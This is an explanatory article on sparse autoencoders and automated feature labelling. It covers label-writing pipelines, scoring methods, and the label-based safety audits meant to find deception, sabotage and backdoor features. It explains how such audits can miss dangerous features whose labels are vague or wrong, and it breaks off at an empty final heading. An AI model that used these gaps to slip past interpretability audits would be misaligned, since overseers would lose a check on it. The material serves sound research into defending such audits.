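# Reliability of Automated Labels for Millions of Dictionary Features

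## Feature dictionaries, their labels and the audits built on them

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers called activations. People learn almost nothing from looking at these numbers directly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few features from a large set. Each feature is a direction in the activations, with a number for how strongly it is active on each token. The set of features that an SAE learns for one place in a model is its dictionary.

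Large dictionaries hold millions of features, so a second language model writes a short description of each feature, called its label, after seeing some of the text on which the feature is active. Papers also call labels "explanations" or "interpretations". Safety researchers hope to use labels to find the parts of a model related to deception, sabotage or backdoors (harmful behaviours that appear only when triggered). Whether this works depends on how often the labels are right and which features are mislabelled.

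### Why single neurons are hard to read

The neuron, a single number in the list, would be the natural unit to study if each one responded to one coherent concept. Researchers have found some of these monosemantic neurons in image models, including some that respond to curves and others that respond to dog snouts. They seem to be rare in large language models, where most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

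The leading explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A space with m dimensions can hold only m directions at right angles, but many more that are nearly so. A network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions, with some interference, where one active feature slightly changes the readings of others. Interference does little harm when features are sparse (active on few inputs), because overlapping features are then seldom active together. One toy network had to fit five features into two dimensions. It kept only the two most important when the features were active most of the time, but stored more when they were sparse, in directions that were not all at right angles.

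In the simplest case, two features share a single number, which the first pushes up and the second pushes down. A readout that keeps only positive values recovers the first feature, and one that keeps only negative values recovers the second. Both go wrong only when the two features are active together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that as the features get sparser, a readout with such a cut-off recovers nearly all the variation in both, while every purely linear readout misses at least half of the variation in each.

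Shi and colleagues point out that neurons can be polysemantic even without superposition, because a network could keep its features perfectly separate but represent them along directions rotated away from the neurons. In both cases, the practical advice is to look for directions instead of neurons. Nobody knows the true directions in a trained network, so researchers have to estimate them.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

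An SAE is one method of estimating them. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Write x for the model's activity at one token. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes an activation for each feature i:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the direction the encoder checks for, bᵢ is an offset that works as a threshold, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. The feature stays silent unless x points far enough along eᵢ. The second half, the decoder, then tries to rebuild x from the active features:

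x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each dᵢ is the feature's decoder direction and c is a constant. Training adjusts all these quantities to make the following loss small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises all feature activity, which pushes most features to zero on any given token, and λ sets the strength of this sparsity penalty. The penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise reduce it by shrinking fᵢ and lengthening dᵢ, without making the features any sparser. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) replaced the penalty with TopK, a rule that keeps the k largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero.

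Each feature has an activation, which records when the feature is present and how strongly, and a decoder direction, which is what the feature adds to the reconstructed activity and therefore contributes to the later layers.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on small open models and found that feature 556 activates mostly on apostrophes, especially when it activates strongly. Subtracting the feature's contribution from the model's activity reduced the next-token prediction of "s", as in "let's", more than that of any other token. The feature's activation therefore marks the apostrophe, while its direction helps the model predict the letter after it. The feature is close to monosemantic, whereas the raw dimension that best tracks apostrophes carries different information at different activation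 strengths.

Feature 556 does not fire on every apostrophe, though. Other features in the same dictionary cover the ones in "they'll" and "don't", so the label "apostrophes" is too broad. As an invented example, suppose a test text contains 400 apostrophes and the feature is active on 100 tokens, 95 of them apostrophes. The label's recall, the share of the feature's real activations that it predicts, is 95%. Its precision, the share of its predictions that are right, is 95 out of 400, or about 24%. A person who saw only the feature's activating examples would miss the 305 wrong predictions and find the label excellent.

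### From thousands of features to tens of millions

The dictionaries of 2023 held thousands of features. In 2024, Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries of 131,072 features on GPT-2 small, an old and tiny model, and the two largest published efforts on commercial models each produced more than ten million features. Many of those features were dead, which both groups defined as not activating over ten million tokens.

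| Model (2024) | Features in the dictionary | Dead | Live, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

"Dead" is a slightly loose term. A feature for something that appears once in fifty million tokens would probably count as dead under this definition, and so might a feature for a rare trigger of bad behaviour.

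*Gemma Scope* (2024), an open release from Google DeepMind, contains more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million features, though many of them probably overlap. Its open successor, Gemma Scope 2 (December 2025), covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models up to the 27-billion-parameter version. Although it was releasing more of these tools, the team said in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

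Templeton and colleagues found that the rarer a concept is in text, the larger a dictionary must be to contain a feature for it. Gao and colleagues found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction quality. Anyone who wants a feature for something rare and specific in a strong model, as safety auditors usually do, therefore ends up with millions of other features as well.

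The largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary has 12 million live features, too many for anyone to read. At one minute per feature, reading them would take one person 200,000 hours, or about a hundred years of full-time work, and that dictionary covers only one layer. Templeton and colleagues state that their SAEs contain "too many features to inspect exhaustively". Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, which helps someone who is studying one prompt. But the set changes from token to token, so the small number does little to help someone who wants to rule something out across all prompts.

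### Enumerative safety

Researchers studied superposition partly because they wanted to rule out unwanted behavior in all circumstances. In a section on strategy, Elhage and colleagues wrote that they would like to be confident that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate, but that no one knew how to show this. They thought the most promising tool was the ability to list every feature, which they described as a "universal quantifier over the fundamental units of neural network computation". With a complete list, a researcher could make statements that begin "for all features". The list might also expose dangers that nobody had thought to test for, since it would in some sense cover everything the network does.

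They said the list would have to be complete, which requires solving superposition, and they expected every way of doing that to look very difficult for a serious language model. They also conceded in a footnote that even a complete list would not be enough. A model that represents the world will have to represent deception, just as a novelist does, so we shouldn't hope to find no deception features at all. The useful claim would be that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits, the groups of connected features that carry out a computation.

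A year later Chris Olah, one of the same researchers, returned to the idea in an informal note, *Interpretability Dreams* (2023). He thought there might be a path to claims such as "a model will never lie" if the field could solve both superposition and scalability. A complete set of features would then give "a hook to enumerate over". He called this "a vague, highly speculative idea". He worried that there might be too many features to understand, and hoped that they would fall into families that people could study together, much as a large database is manageable because it has a structure. He accepted that the other way to scale, having AI systems do the interpreting, might be necessary, but he was uneasy about relying on AI to audit the safety of AI, because it is unclear whether the auditing model can be trusted.

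Cunningham and colleagues called enumerative safety an "ambitious dream" and credited the idea to Elhage and colleagues. They defined it as explaining a model's computations in terms of a complete list of its features, and thereby guaranteeing that the model will not behave dangerously.

The largest dictionaries of 2024 were far from complete. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception, power-seeking and backdoors in code, but warned against reading much into the mere existence of such features. They thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of all the features in the model, though they had no estimate of the true number. They expected that finding a full set across all layers would take far more computing power than training the model had. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activity with their dictionary's reconstruction of it, GPT-4 predicted text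 about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Whatever accounted for the difference was missing from the dictionary, so no label described it.

*Critiques of Interpretability*, a section of an AI safety textbook, argues that risk often comes from high-level behaviour rather than single features, so a search for the risky parts can miss it. This extends the point made in the 2022 footnote. It counts against any attempt to declare a model safe by checking its features one at a time, even with a complete list of features and perfect labels.

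### How a label-based audit works

With too many features to read, the obvious shortcut is to let the labels do the first round of reading. Anthropic has written out a procedure of this kind in a post that sketches three hypothetical safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a given use. The sketch that relies on SAEs is aimed at sabotage by the model itself, and its opening moves amount to a label-based audit:

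1. **Label every feature.** The developer trains dictionaries on all layers of the model and runs automatic labelling on everything in them. Anthropic would give the labelling to a weaker model that had shown no worrying ability in sabotage tests, which is one reply to Olah's worry about trust.
2. **Search the labels.** The auditors list the concepts that matter, such as deception, secret agendas and malign plans, and pick out the features whose labels relate to them. The public feature browser Neuronpedia already has a search box for this.
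3. **Inspect the flagged features.** People examine each one by hand. Anthropic sorts them into features of moderate concern, such as deception, and features of high concern, such as intent to carry out a harmful plan.
4. **Reach a verdict.** If the flagged features prove harmless, or stay silent while the model does its work, the auditors conclude that they have found no sign of danger.

In Anthropic's own version, the developer would also prompt the model to misbehave, or push its activity toward misbehavior, and note which features respond. After release, it would monitor the worrying features and end any session in which a high-concern feature fired. It would also try the whole procedure on models deliberately trained to be malicious. Still, Anthropic did not think that any of its three sketches fully dealt with the risk of sabotage, and it described the problem of features missing from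 the dictionary as hard to solve. Templeton and colleagues, who had real dictionaries to search, relied mainly on targeted prompts. They used the labels as something like variable names, to see at a glance which features a prompt had activated.

Without those additions, the verdict in step 4 rests mostly on unchecked labels. If the search flags 2,000 of 12 million features, and people study all 2,000 carefully and find nothing wrong, the audit's conclusion still covers the other 11,998,000. The only evidence about each of those is that its label did not match the search, and nobody examined the feature to check the label.

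If a harmless feature gets an alarming label, somebody opens it in step 3, sees the error and loses only a few minutes. But if a dangerous feature gets a harmless label, or one too vague to match any search term, it never reaches step 3. More careful inspection cannot help, because people inspect only features selected by their labels. This weakens negative findings but not positive ones, which rest on features that somebody has looked at. A negative finding relies on the labels of features that nobody opened, so its chance of being wrong depends on how often labelling fails on dangerous features.

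Features of high concern may be hard to find and label. In a comment on the sketch, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill asked how the developer would find them at all. Automatic labelling needs examples of a feature firing, but a feature such as intent to carry out a harmful plan must almost never fire in ordinary use, since under Anthropic's plan more than a handful of activations would lead the developer to withdraw the model. Ordinary text may therefore supply few or no examples for labelling, and the SAE may not learn the feature in the first place. Goldowsky-Dill suggested several workarounds, including learning features from transcripts of harmful behaviour, but thought each would leave real doubt about whether the features carry over to the model in normal use. The reply on behalf of the sketch agreed that this was an open problem that might have no solution.

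## How a language model writes a label

The standard way of labelling features comes from an experiment on neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe neurons in the much older and smaller GPT-2. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes their procedure. The OpenAI team ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 and recorded how strongly each neuron activated on each token. For each neuron, they kept the five excerpts with the highest activation on any single token. GPT-4 received these as a list of tokens, each with its activation beside it, and wrote a short description. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) reports that the team used strongly activating excerpts because they worked better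 than random ones.

OpenAI released labels for all 307,200 neurons and reported that the vast majority scored poorly. Just over 1,000, about 0.3%, reached a score of 0.8 on a test of how well GPT-4 could predict a neuron's activity from its label, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. Polysemantic neurons, which no short label fits, account for some of the low scores. Researchers later applied the labelling method to SAE features with few changes, so those labels share a limitation that OpenAI pointed out at the time of its release. A label describes a correlation found in one body of text and may be very inaccurate on other kinds of text.

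### From raw text to a one-line description

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) built an open-source version of the pipeline and used it on dictionaries for two open models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

1. **Run the model on a labelling corpus.** They took 10 million tokens from RedPajama-v2, a public collection of training text, and fed them to the model in stretches of 256 tokens.
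2. **Store the activations.** For each token they recorded which features were active and how strongly. Fewer than 60 features are active on a typical token, so a dictionary of 131,000 features yields at most about 600 million non-zero values, out of 1.3 trillion.
3. **Choose activating examples.** Each feature gets 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, and the active tokens can fall anywhere in the excerpt.
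4. **Mark the active tokens.** Double angle brackets go around each run of active tokens, and the activation strengths follow the excerpt. In a sample excerpt about someone who was "over the moon", the brackets enclose those three words, and the list below gives them strengths of 5, 6 and 9.
5. **Prompt the explainer.** Llama 3.1 70B receives the excerpts, some instructions and a few worked examples, and returns a short description.

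The marking in step 4 follows Lee and colleagues, who found that GPT-4's original list format used about four times as many tokens as the text. Putting brackets around the active tokens cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 886. It also improved labels written by the weaker GPT-3.5, but made no clear difference to those written by GPT-4.

Under the instructions in step 5, the explainer must concisely summarize what the examples have in common, may not list possible interpretations, and may ignore uninformative examples. These rules keep labels readable, but they probably also make features look simpler than they are, because they discourage the explainer from naming both meanings when a feature has two unrelated ones.

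One example feature from Paulo and colleagues was active in phrases such as "were forced to retreat", "want to quickly circle back" and "a return of responsibility". The explainer described it as prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often indicating a return, a reversal or a shift in position, state or context. Someone searching for "return" would find the feature, but its label also covers many verbs unrelated to going back.

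Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing labels this way costs $200 per million features. At that price, labelling the 12 million live features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would cost $2,400. The estimate looks low, because their prices for testing labels work out at about 34 cents per million tokens, and at that rate the 1,280 tokens of examples alone would cost over $400 per million features. Even so, labelling with a model would cost far less than a hundred years of human reading.

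Giving the explainer, the model that writes the label, more examples or more room to reason does little to improve labels, and neither does using a larger model. One measure Paulo and colleagues used was a detection score, for which a second model sees only the label and judges which excerpts activate the feature. Random labels score about 0.51. Going from 10 examples to 40 raised the median from 0.71 to 0.74, and going to 60 added nothing. Asking the explainer to reason step by step did not help. The small Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.70 as the explainer, the 70B model 0.74 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.75, while a human who labelled 100 features scored 0.74. Today's models are far stronger than any of these, but if a person does no better than Llama 70B, much of the limit must lie in the examples, the features or the scoring, and a stronger explainer will not remove it.

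But explainers also make mistakes of their own. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a system for diagnosing bad labels, distinguishes labels that miss a surface pattern, such as a shared word ending, from labels that miss a shared context, such as a topic or tone. In both cases the explainer overlooked a pattern that was in the examples.

### Strong examples or the whole range

The wording of a label depends most on which activating examples the explainer sees. Paulo and colleagues compared three options on more than 500 features: only the strongest examples, a random sample of all activating examples, and a sample spread evenly over the deciles, which are ten equal groups of a feature's activating examples sorted by strength. They tested each label on 100 activating excerpts, ten from each decile, and 100 excerpts on which the feature was inactive.

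Writing labels from the strongest examples raised precision but lowered recall. These labels were the best at rejecting text that did not activate the feature, but they recognised activating text less accurately outside the top of the activation range, and least accurately in the lowest deciles. Labels written from the whole range also lost accuracy on weak activations, but less.

On average the difference is small. The median detection score was 0.72 with the strongest examples and 0.74 with either of the broader samples. A test on individual marked tokens gave 0.73 for the strongest examples and 0.77 for the even spread. A third test, which compares numerical summaries of the label and the text, slightly favoured the strongest examples. These medians hide large swings on single features, and the swings go both ways:

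| Feature | Label from the strongest examples | Detection | Label from the whole range | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Buffer" | A buffer as something that separates or protects | 0.74 | Buffers, zones and cushions, but also "buff" and "Buffy" | 0.93 |
| Food | Food and eating, often with leftovers | 0.89 | Tokens near prepositions, articles and words of possession or quantity | 0.54 |

The first feature seems to respond partly to the letters "buff", which its strongest examples don't reveal. For the second, the weaker examples obscured a clear pattern, so its label is little better than a random one.

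Each of these errors could cause a search of the labels to miss a relevant feature. Someone searching for "food" would find the second feature by its narrow label but not by its broad one. A narrow label, however, can describe a feature's strongest activations accurately and still omit the weaker ones that an auditor cares about. Since a label costs a fraction of a cent, it would be reasonable to write one from each kind of sample and search both.

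Paulo and colleagues point out that if they had scored labels only on the strongest examples, as was common, they would not have seen the loss on weak activations.

Researchers still differ in which examples they show the explainer. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines the two approaches, using up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the activation range. Its excerpts contain only the target token and up to 32 tokens before it. Later text can be left out because it cannot affect an activation in a model that reads from left to right. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes sampling across the range as typical, with labels of 10 to 20 tokens. Other work from 2026 still shows the explainer only the strongest examples.

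### Features that stay silent on the corpus

All of this assumes that there are examples to choose from. Paulo and colleagues found that many features in a 131,000-feature dictionary for Gemma 2 9B hardly fired on their corpus, or never did. The shares, averaged over layers, depended heavily on the text and on how much of it the model saw at once:

| Dictionary | Labelling corpus | Tokens per stretch | Fired fewer than about 200 times | Never fired |
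|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 features | RedPajama-v2 | 256 | 30% | 15% |
| 131,000 features | RedPajama-v2 | 1,024 | not given | 5% |
| 131,000 features | The Pile | 256 | 15% | 1% |
| 16,000 features | RedPajama-v2 | 256 | about 10% | not given |

The 15% in the first row is nearly 20,000 features per layer for which the explainer has no examples to work from. Most of them are not dead, because they fire when the model gets longer passages or text from the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data. For features that did fire, changing the corpus barely affected the scores. The choice of corpus therefore affects which features get a label much more than how good the labels are.

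The smaller dictionary had fewer rare features, and Paulo and colleagues suggest that the larger one had learned more features specific to its training data. So the large dictionaries that safety auditors need have a larger share of features with few examples.

A larger corpus helps find examples of rare features, but it may have to be very large. Suppose a feature fires on average once in 50 million tokens, independently each time. The chance that it never fires in 10 million tokens is e^(−0.2), or about 82%, and collecting 40 examples would take around 2 billion tokens. If its activations cluster, as they would when one document repeats a phrase, the chance of finding none is even higher. If ordinary text never activates the feature, as Goldowsky-Dill feared, a larger corpus will not help.

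### Features that depend on long contexts

A feature that fires often can still get a poor label if the excerpts are too short. Thirty-two tokens are enough to show a word, a phrase or perhaps a topic, but not that a speaker has contradicted something said two pages earlier. Paulo and colleagues expected their pipeline to do badly on features that depend on longer contexts, and left them for future work. Longer excerpts would mean fewer examples per prompt or a more expensive explainer. Moderate changes in excerpt length did not affect their scores much, but those scores were averaged over all features, so they would barely reflect a change in the few that depend on long contexts.

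Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, changed the features themselves. They averaged the model's activity over a whole turn of a conversation and trained an SAE on the averages, so each feature describes a turn instead of a token. Claude labelled these features from their 25 strongest examples and saw the full text of each turn.

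In one example, an assistant says that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95, when the correct answer is 88. One of the turn-level features active on this answer was labelled as incorrect answers to digit-exclusion puzzles. The ordinary per-token features were labelled as being about digits and numerical reasoning, and none indicated that the answer was wrong. Der and colleagues picked this example by hand because the contrast was clear. In their larger tests, a judge model saw a summary of a turn and two lists of feature labels, and chose the turn-level list as the more complete description in 88% of comparisons. But when the judge used the labels to pick the right turn from ten candidates, it succeeded 95% of the time with the best per-token list and only 74% with the turn-level list, because averaging loses the details that make a text recognisable.

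In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did something similar with ordinary text, averaging over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. They drew 1,000 features at random from each dictionary and had a judge model look for a stable concept that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain. The judge found such a concept in 34.8% of the chunk-level features and 17.2% of the features from a standard per-token SAE. They also looked for features that detect backtracking, where a writer abandons one plan and tries another. After they removed cue words such as "wait", the chunk-level feature still detected 66% of the passages, while the per-token features detected fewer than 5%.

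This last result should worry anyone who relies on per-token dictionaries. If most examples of a feature that fires on "wait" involve backtracking, the feature might well get the label "backtracking", yet it would miss nearly every case phrased differently. One of the per-token SAEs did best on the original passages, which kept the cue words, so an evaluation on natural text alone would not have exposed this weakness.

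### Writing labels without examples

A newer approach does away with activating examples when it writes a label. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, train a language model to put a feature's decoder direction into words. The model receives a fixed prompt ending in "The target concept is:", and at one layer they add the direction to its activity on the last four tokens of the prompt:

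h′ = h + α n v̂

Here h is the activity at a token, v̂ is the decoder direction scaled to length one, n is the average length of h over those four tokens, and α, normally 0.2, sets the strength. The model then completes the sentence. Training adjusts only the parts of the model after that layer, so the direction keeps its meaning up to the point where it enters the model.

They needed features with trustworthy labels for training data, and first looked at the labels on Neuronpedia, which an explainer had written from top-activating examples. They hand-checked 200 random features from one layer of the Gemma Scope 2 release for Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of them, the strongest examples had no coherent pattern. Of the other 45, the label was accurate for 23 and inaccurate for 22, so only 11.5% of the sample had both a clear pattern and an accurate label. With a sample of 200, the true share for that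 dictionary could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 17%, and other layers may differ, but this is a very poor result for labels that people can search today.

Meng and colleagues therefore filtered the pairs heavily. A judge model compared each label with up to 12 marked examples and rated how consistent the examples were and how specific the label was. Pairs that passed went through a stricter round, which required both ratings to be at least 4 out of 5 and the label to fit at least seven of eight examples. They looked at 50 of the surviving pairs and found them generally sound. They trained on up to 48,000 pairs per dictionary and held others back for testing.

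The best version, built on Gemma 3 27B at layer 16, agreed with the existing label for 52% of held-out features that met the training standard and 56% of those that met a stricter one. Without training, the same model agreed for under 2%. Agreement was much lower at late layers (about 25% at layer 53) and in small models. On a second dictionary for the same layer, the trained model reached about 65% agreement without further training.

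These figures somewhat overstate agreement, since the judge counted a label as agreeing even if it was broader or narrower than the reference, or just closely associated with it. But a disagreement doesn't always mean the new method's label was wrong. For one feature whose strongest token was always "forever", Neuronpedia's label was about lasting and eternal states, and the new method's was just "forever".

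This method can produce a label even for a feature that never fires on the corpus, because the feature still has a decoder direction. Nobody yet knows whether such a label would be good. Every feature in the main tests had passed a filter that required clear activating examples and an accurate label, so the results cover features that the older method already handles well.

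## How a label is scored

Researchers test a label by giving it to a second model, the scorer, and comparing the scorer's predictions with the feature's real activity. A July 2024 blog post from EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, like "apostrophes" for feature 556, so it has high recall but low precision. "'Stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow, so it has high precision but low recall. Most scoring methods in use are much better at detecting labels that are too narrow than labels that are too broad.

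### Simulation

The oldest method is simulation, which OpenAI introduced with its neuron labels in 2023. The scorer reads the label and a passage, then predicts how strongly the feature is active on each token, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions s and the true activations a, taken over all tokens t in the test:

r = Σₜ (aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄) / √( Σₜ (aₜ − ā)² · Σₜ (sₜ − s̄)² )

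Here ā and s̄ are averages. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the feature, and 0 means that they are unrelated to it. Multiplying every prediction by the same positive number does not change the score, so the scorer only has to predict the feature's pattern, not its scale.

Atkinson and Feucht report that OpenAI scored labels by correlation and found this a reasonable substitute for ablation scoring, which intervenes on the neuron inside the network and takes more compute. OpenAI also checked that people preferred the labels with higher scores, because a label might help GPT-4 predict the neuron's activations in a way no human reader could follow.

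Simulation is slow, so researchers usually run it on a small "top-and-random" sample, which mixes the passages that activate the feature most strongly with randomly chosen ones. The choice of sample affects what the score means. OpenAI took a score of 0.8 to mean that a label accounted for most of a neuron's top-activating behaviour, which does not include weak activations.

### Detection and fuzzing

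In detection, the scorer no longer has to find the active token. It reads the label and a handful of passages, and answers 1 or 0 for each, depending on whether it thinks the feature is active anywhere in the passage. The score is the share of correct answers, which *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) writes as

DSᵢ = (1/|Cᵢ|) Σ 1{ŷᵢ(c) = yᵢ(c)}

where the sum runs over the test passages c in the set Cᵢ for feature i, yᵢ(c) is 1 if the feature fires somewhere in c, and ŷᵢ(c) is the scorer's answer.

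Researchers choose test passages in different ways. EleutherAI used 50 activating passages, five from each decile of activation strength, and 20 random inactive ones. A scorer that always answered "yes" would be right 71% of the time, so EleutherAI reported balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two kinds of passage, which gives that scorer 50%. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) used only the ten strongest passages and ten random ones. It reported the AUROC, the chance that the scorer gives a random activating passage a higher value than a random inactive one. Strong activations are usually easier to recognise than weak ones, so a detection score of 0.8 on one of these tests is not equivalent to 0.8 on the other.

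Fuzzing tests a label on individual tokens. The scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether every marked token fits the label. For each decile, EleutherAI marked the active tokens in five passages and random inactive tokens in two more. The number of inactive tokens marked matched the average number of active tokens across all the examples.

EleutherAI found that its scorer, Llama 3 70B, failed badly at recognising wrongly marked passages, even though the marks were random. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) tested fuzzing on 50 features and found that Llama 3.1 70B did worse than simple rules based on the centre of the excerpt and the number of marks. Neither rule needs the label, so a high score on those items is weak evidence that the label is good. Paulo and colleagues let active tokens fall anywhere in an excerpt, which should remove the position clue,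 but wrong marks that always come in average numbers could still be identified by their count.

### One feature, two labels

An invented example shows how far the three methods can disagree. Suppose a feature fires on the verb in descriptions of someone destroying records to hide something. In "She deleted the emails before the auditors came", it fires only on "deleted". One explainer labels the feature "past-tense verbs" and another "people hiding wrongdoing".

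For simulation scoring, this example treats each of the eight words as one token. With the first label, the scorer predicts equal activity on "deleted" and "came", and the correlation is 0.65. With the second, it predicts equal activity on "deleted", "emails" and "auditors", and the correlation is 0.49, so the grammatical label scores higher.

But this depends on the sample. If we add an unrelated eight-word passage that contains one past-tense verb and does not activate the feature, both labels score 0.54. Adding a second such passage lowers the grammatical label's score to 0.47 and raises the other's to 0.55.

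**Detection.** Suppose the scorer is given 100 activating and 100 inactive passages. Almost any passage contains a past-tense verb, so with the first label the scorer accepts all 100 activating passages but also 80 inactive ones, for an accuracy of 60%. With the second label it accepts 95 activating passages and only two inactive ones, for an accuracy of 96.5%.

A fuzzing test might use 100 correctly marked passages and 100 wrongly marked ones. With the first label, the scorer accepts all the correct marks and only ten wrong ones, which fall on other past-tense verbs. With the second, it accepts 95 correct marks and 25 wrong ones, on words like "auditors".

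| Label | Simulation (first passage only) | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past-tense verbs | 0.65 | 60% | 95% |
| People hiding wrongdoing | 0.49 | 96.5% | 85% |

An auditor searching the labels for concealment would find this feature only if it had the second label, but the first label scores higher on two of the three tests.

Paulo and colleagues found similar disagreements between scores for real features. One feature fires on words such as "is" and "is needed" in explanatory sentences, and its label describes verbs that link a subject to further information. The label scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. Another label, about web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. Recognising a marked web address is easy, but simulation also requires identifying which parts of the address activate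 the feature.

Across 800 labels, the rank correlation with simulation scores was 0.75 for fuzzing but only 0.44 for detection. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one method. A high fuzzing score with a low detection score suggests that the label describes the right kind of word but misses the context.

### Surprisal and embedding

Paulo and colleagues also tried two methods that don't ask the scorer for a judgement at all. Surprisal scoring uses a base model, one trained only to predict text, and measures how much the label helps it predict a passage. For a passage x and label z, the value is

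log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀)

where z₀ is the uninformative label "Various unrelated sentences". A label about banking should make a sentence about the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation easier to predict, and do little for a sentence about football. The score is the AUROC of these values, so a good label is one that helps more on activating passages than on inactive ones.

Embedding scoring treats the label as a search query. A small model turns the label and each passage into vectors, and the cosine of the angle between them measures their similarity. The score is again an AUROC, computed from these similarities. A 7-billion-parameter embedding model did not do much better than one with 400 million parameters.

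Embedding similarity seems to depend on what a passage is about, which is a problem for features that respond to grammar or to single words. One feature fires on "plus" and similar connectives. Its label, about logical operators and conjunctions, scored 0.73 on simulation but 0.43 on embedding, because a sentence about the cost of a unit "plus installation" is not about conjunctions. A vague label about words that connect clauses or indicate movement scored 0.74 on embedding, since most of the activating sentences mentioned motion, but only 0.04 on simulation, where the scorer kept choosing the wrong words.

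### Purity and the specificity rubric

The methods so far start from the label and predict the feature. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, introduced a purity score that works in the other direction. They draw passages from across the feature's activation range, and a model rates each one 0, 1 or 2 according to whether it expresses the labelled concept not at all, partly or clearly. They then discard the 1s and rank the remaining passages by how strongly they activate the feature. Purity is the average precision of this ranking:

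AP = Σⱼ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) pⱼ

For each activation threshold j, pⱼ is the share of passages above the threshold that express the concept, and rⱼ is the share of all concept passages that lie above it. Purity is close to 1 when the strongest activations all fit the label, and falls when unrelated passages also activate the feature strongly. One example feature has low purity because it responds to many unrelated words as well as to the word "each".

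Discarding the middle ratings seems sensible because models disagree about them. When Puri and colleagues used GPT-4o's ratings as the reference, the smaller GPT-4o mini matched 93% of the 0s and 79% of the 2s, but only 45% of the 1s.

A label can score high on purity and still be too broad. A feature for the expression "under someone's belt" had the label "belt" and scored high, probably because few of the sampled passages mentioned any other kind of belt. Another measure, clarity, exposed the problem. It tests whether new passages that a model writes from the label alone activate the feature more strongly than ordinary text does, and most of the passages about belts did not.

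Puri and colleagues also looked at existing labels for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, written by an explainer trained to produce labels with high simulation scores. The top 10% by simulation score were barely clearer than the rest and had lower purity. The researchers attribute this to the training, which seems plausible. A score is a poor check on labels from an explainer trained to do well on it, so developers need a different one.

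Templeton and colleagues used a finer rating in 2024 to measure what they called specificity, meaning how reliably the labelled concept is present when the feature fires. Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 activations of each feature:

| Rating | Relation between the label and the text |
|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant throughout the passage |
| 1 | Related to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the active token |
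| 2 | Loosely related to the active token, or related to the text near it |
| 3 | Cleanly identifies the activating text |

Templeton and colleagues plotted the ratings against activation strength instead of averaging them. For the four features they examined this way, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the strongest activations all fitted the label well, and the fit got worse as activations weakened. The bridge feature, for example, activated weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. They could not say whether the worse fit came from the model's uncertainty, interference between features, a flaw in the SAE or a slightly wrong label. They were not very worried, because strong activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour. They had chosen these four features for their simple interpretations, but randomly chosen features did score higher than neurons on the same rubric.

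All of this evidence comes from text on which the feature was active. In the terms used here, the rubric is a graded measure of recall, although it is called "specificity", and the label "the word 'stop'" would get full marks. To test the other direction, researchers need a fair sample of text about the concept to see how often the feature responds. Templeton and colleagues reported that this was harder to do rigorously at scale. As a basic check, they gave the model the opening of the Golden Gate Bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and the feature for the bridge fired strongly each time.

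### Cost and agreement with people

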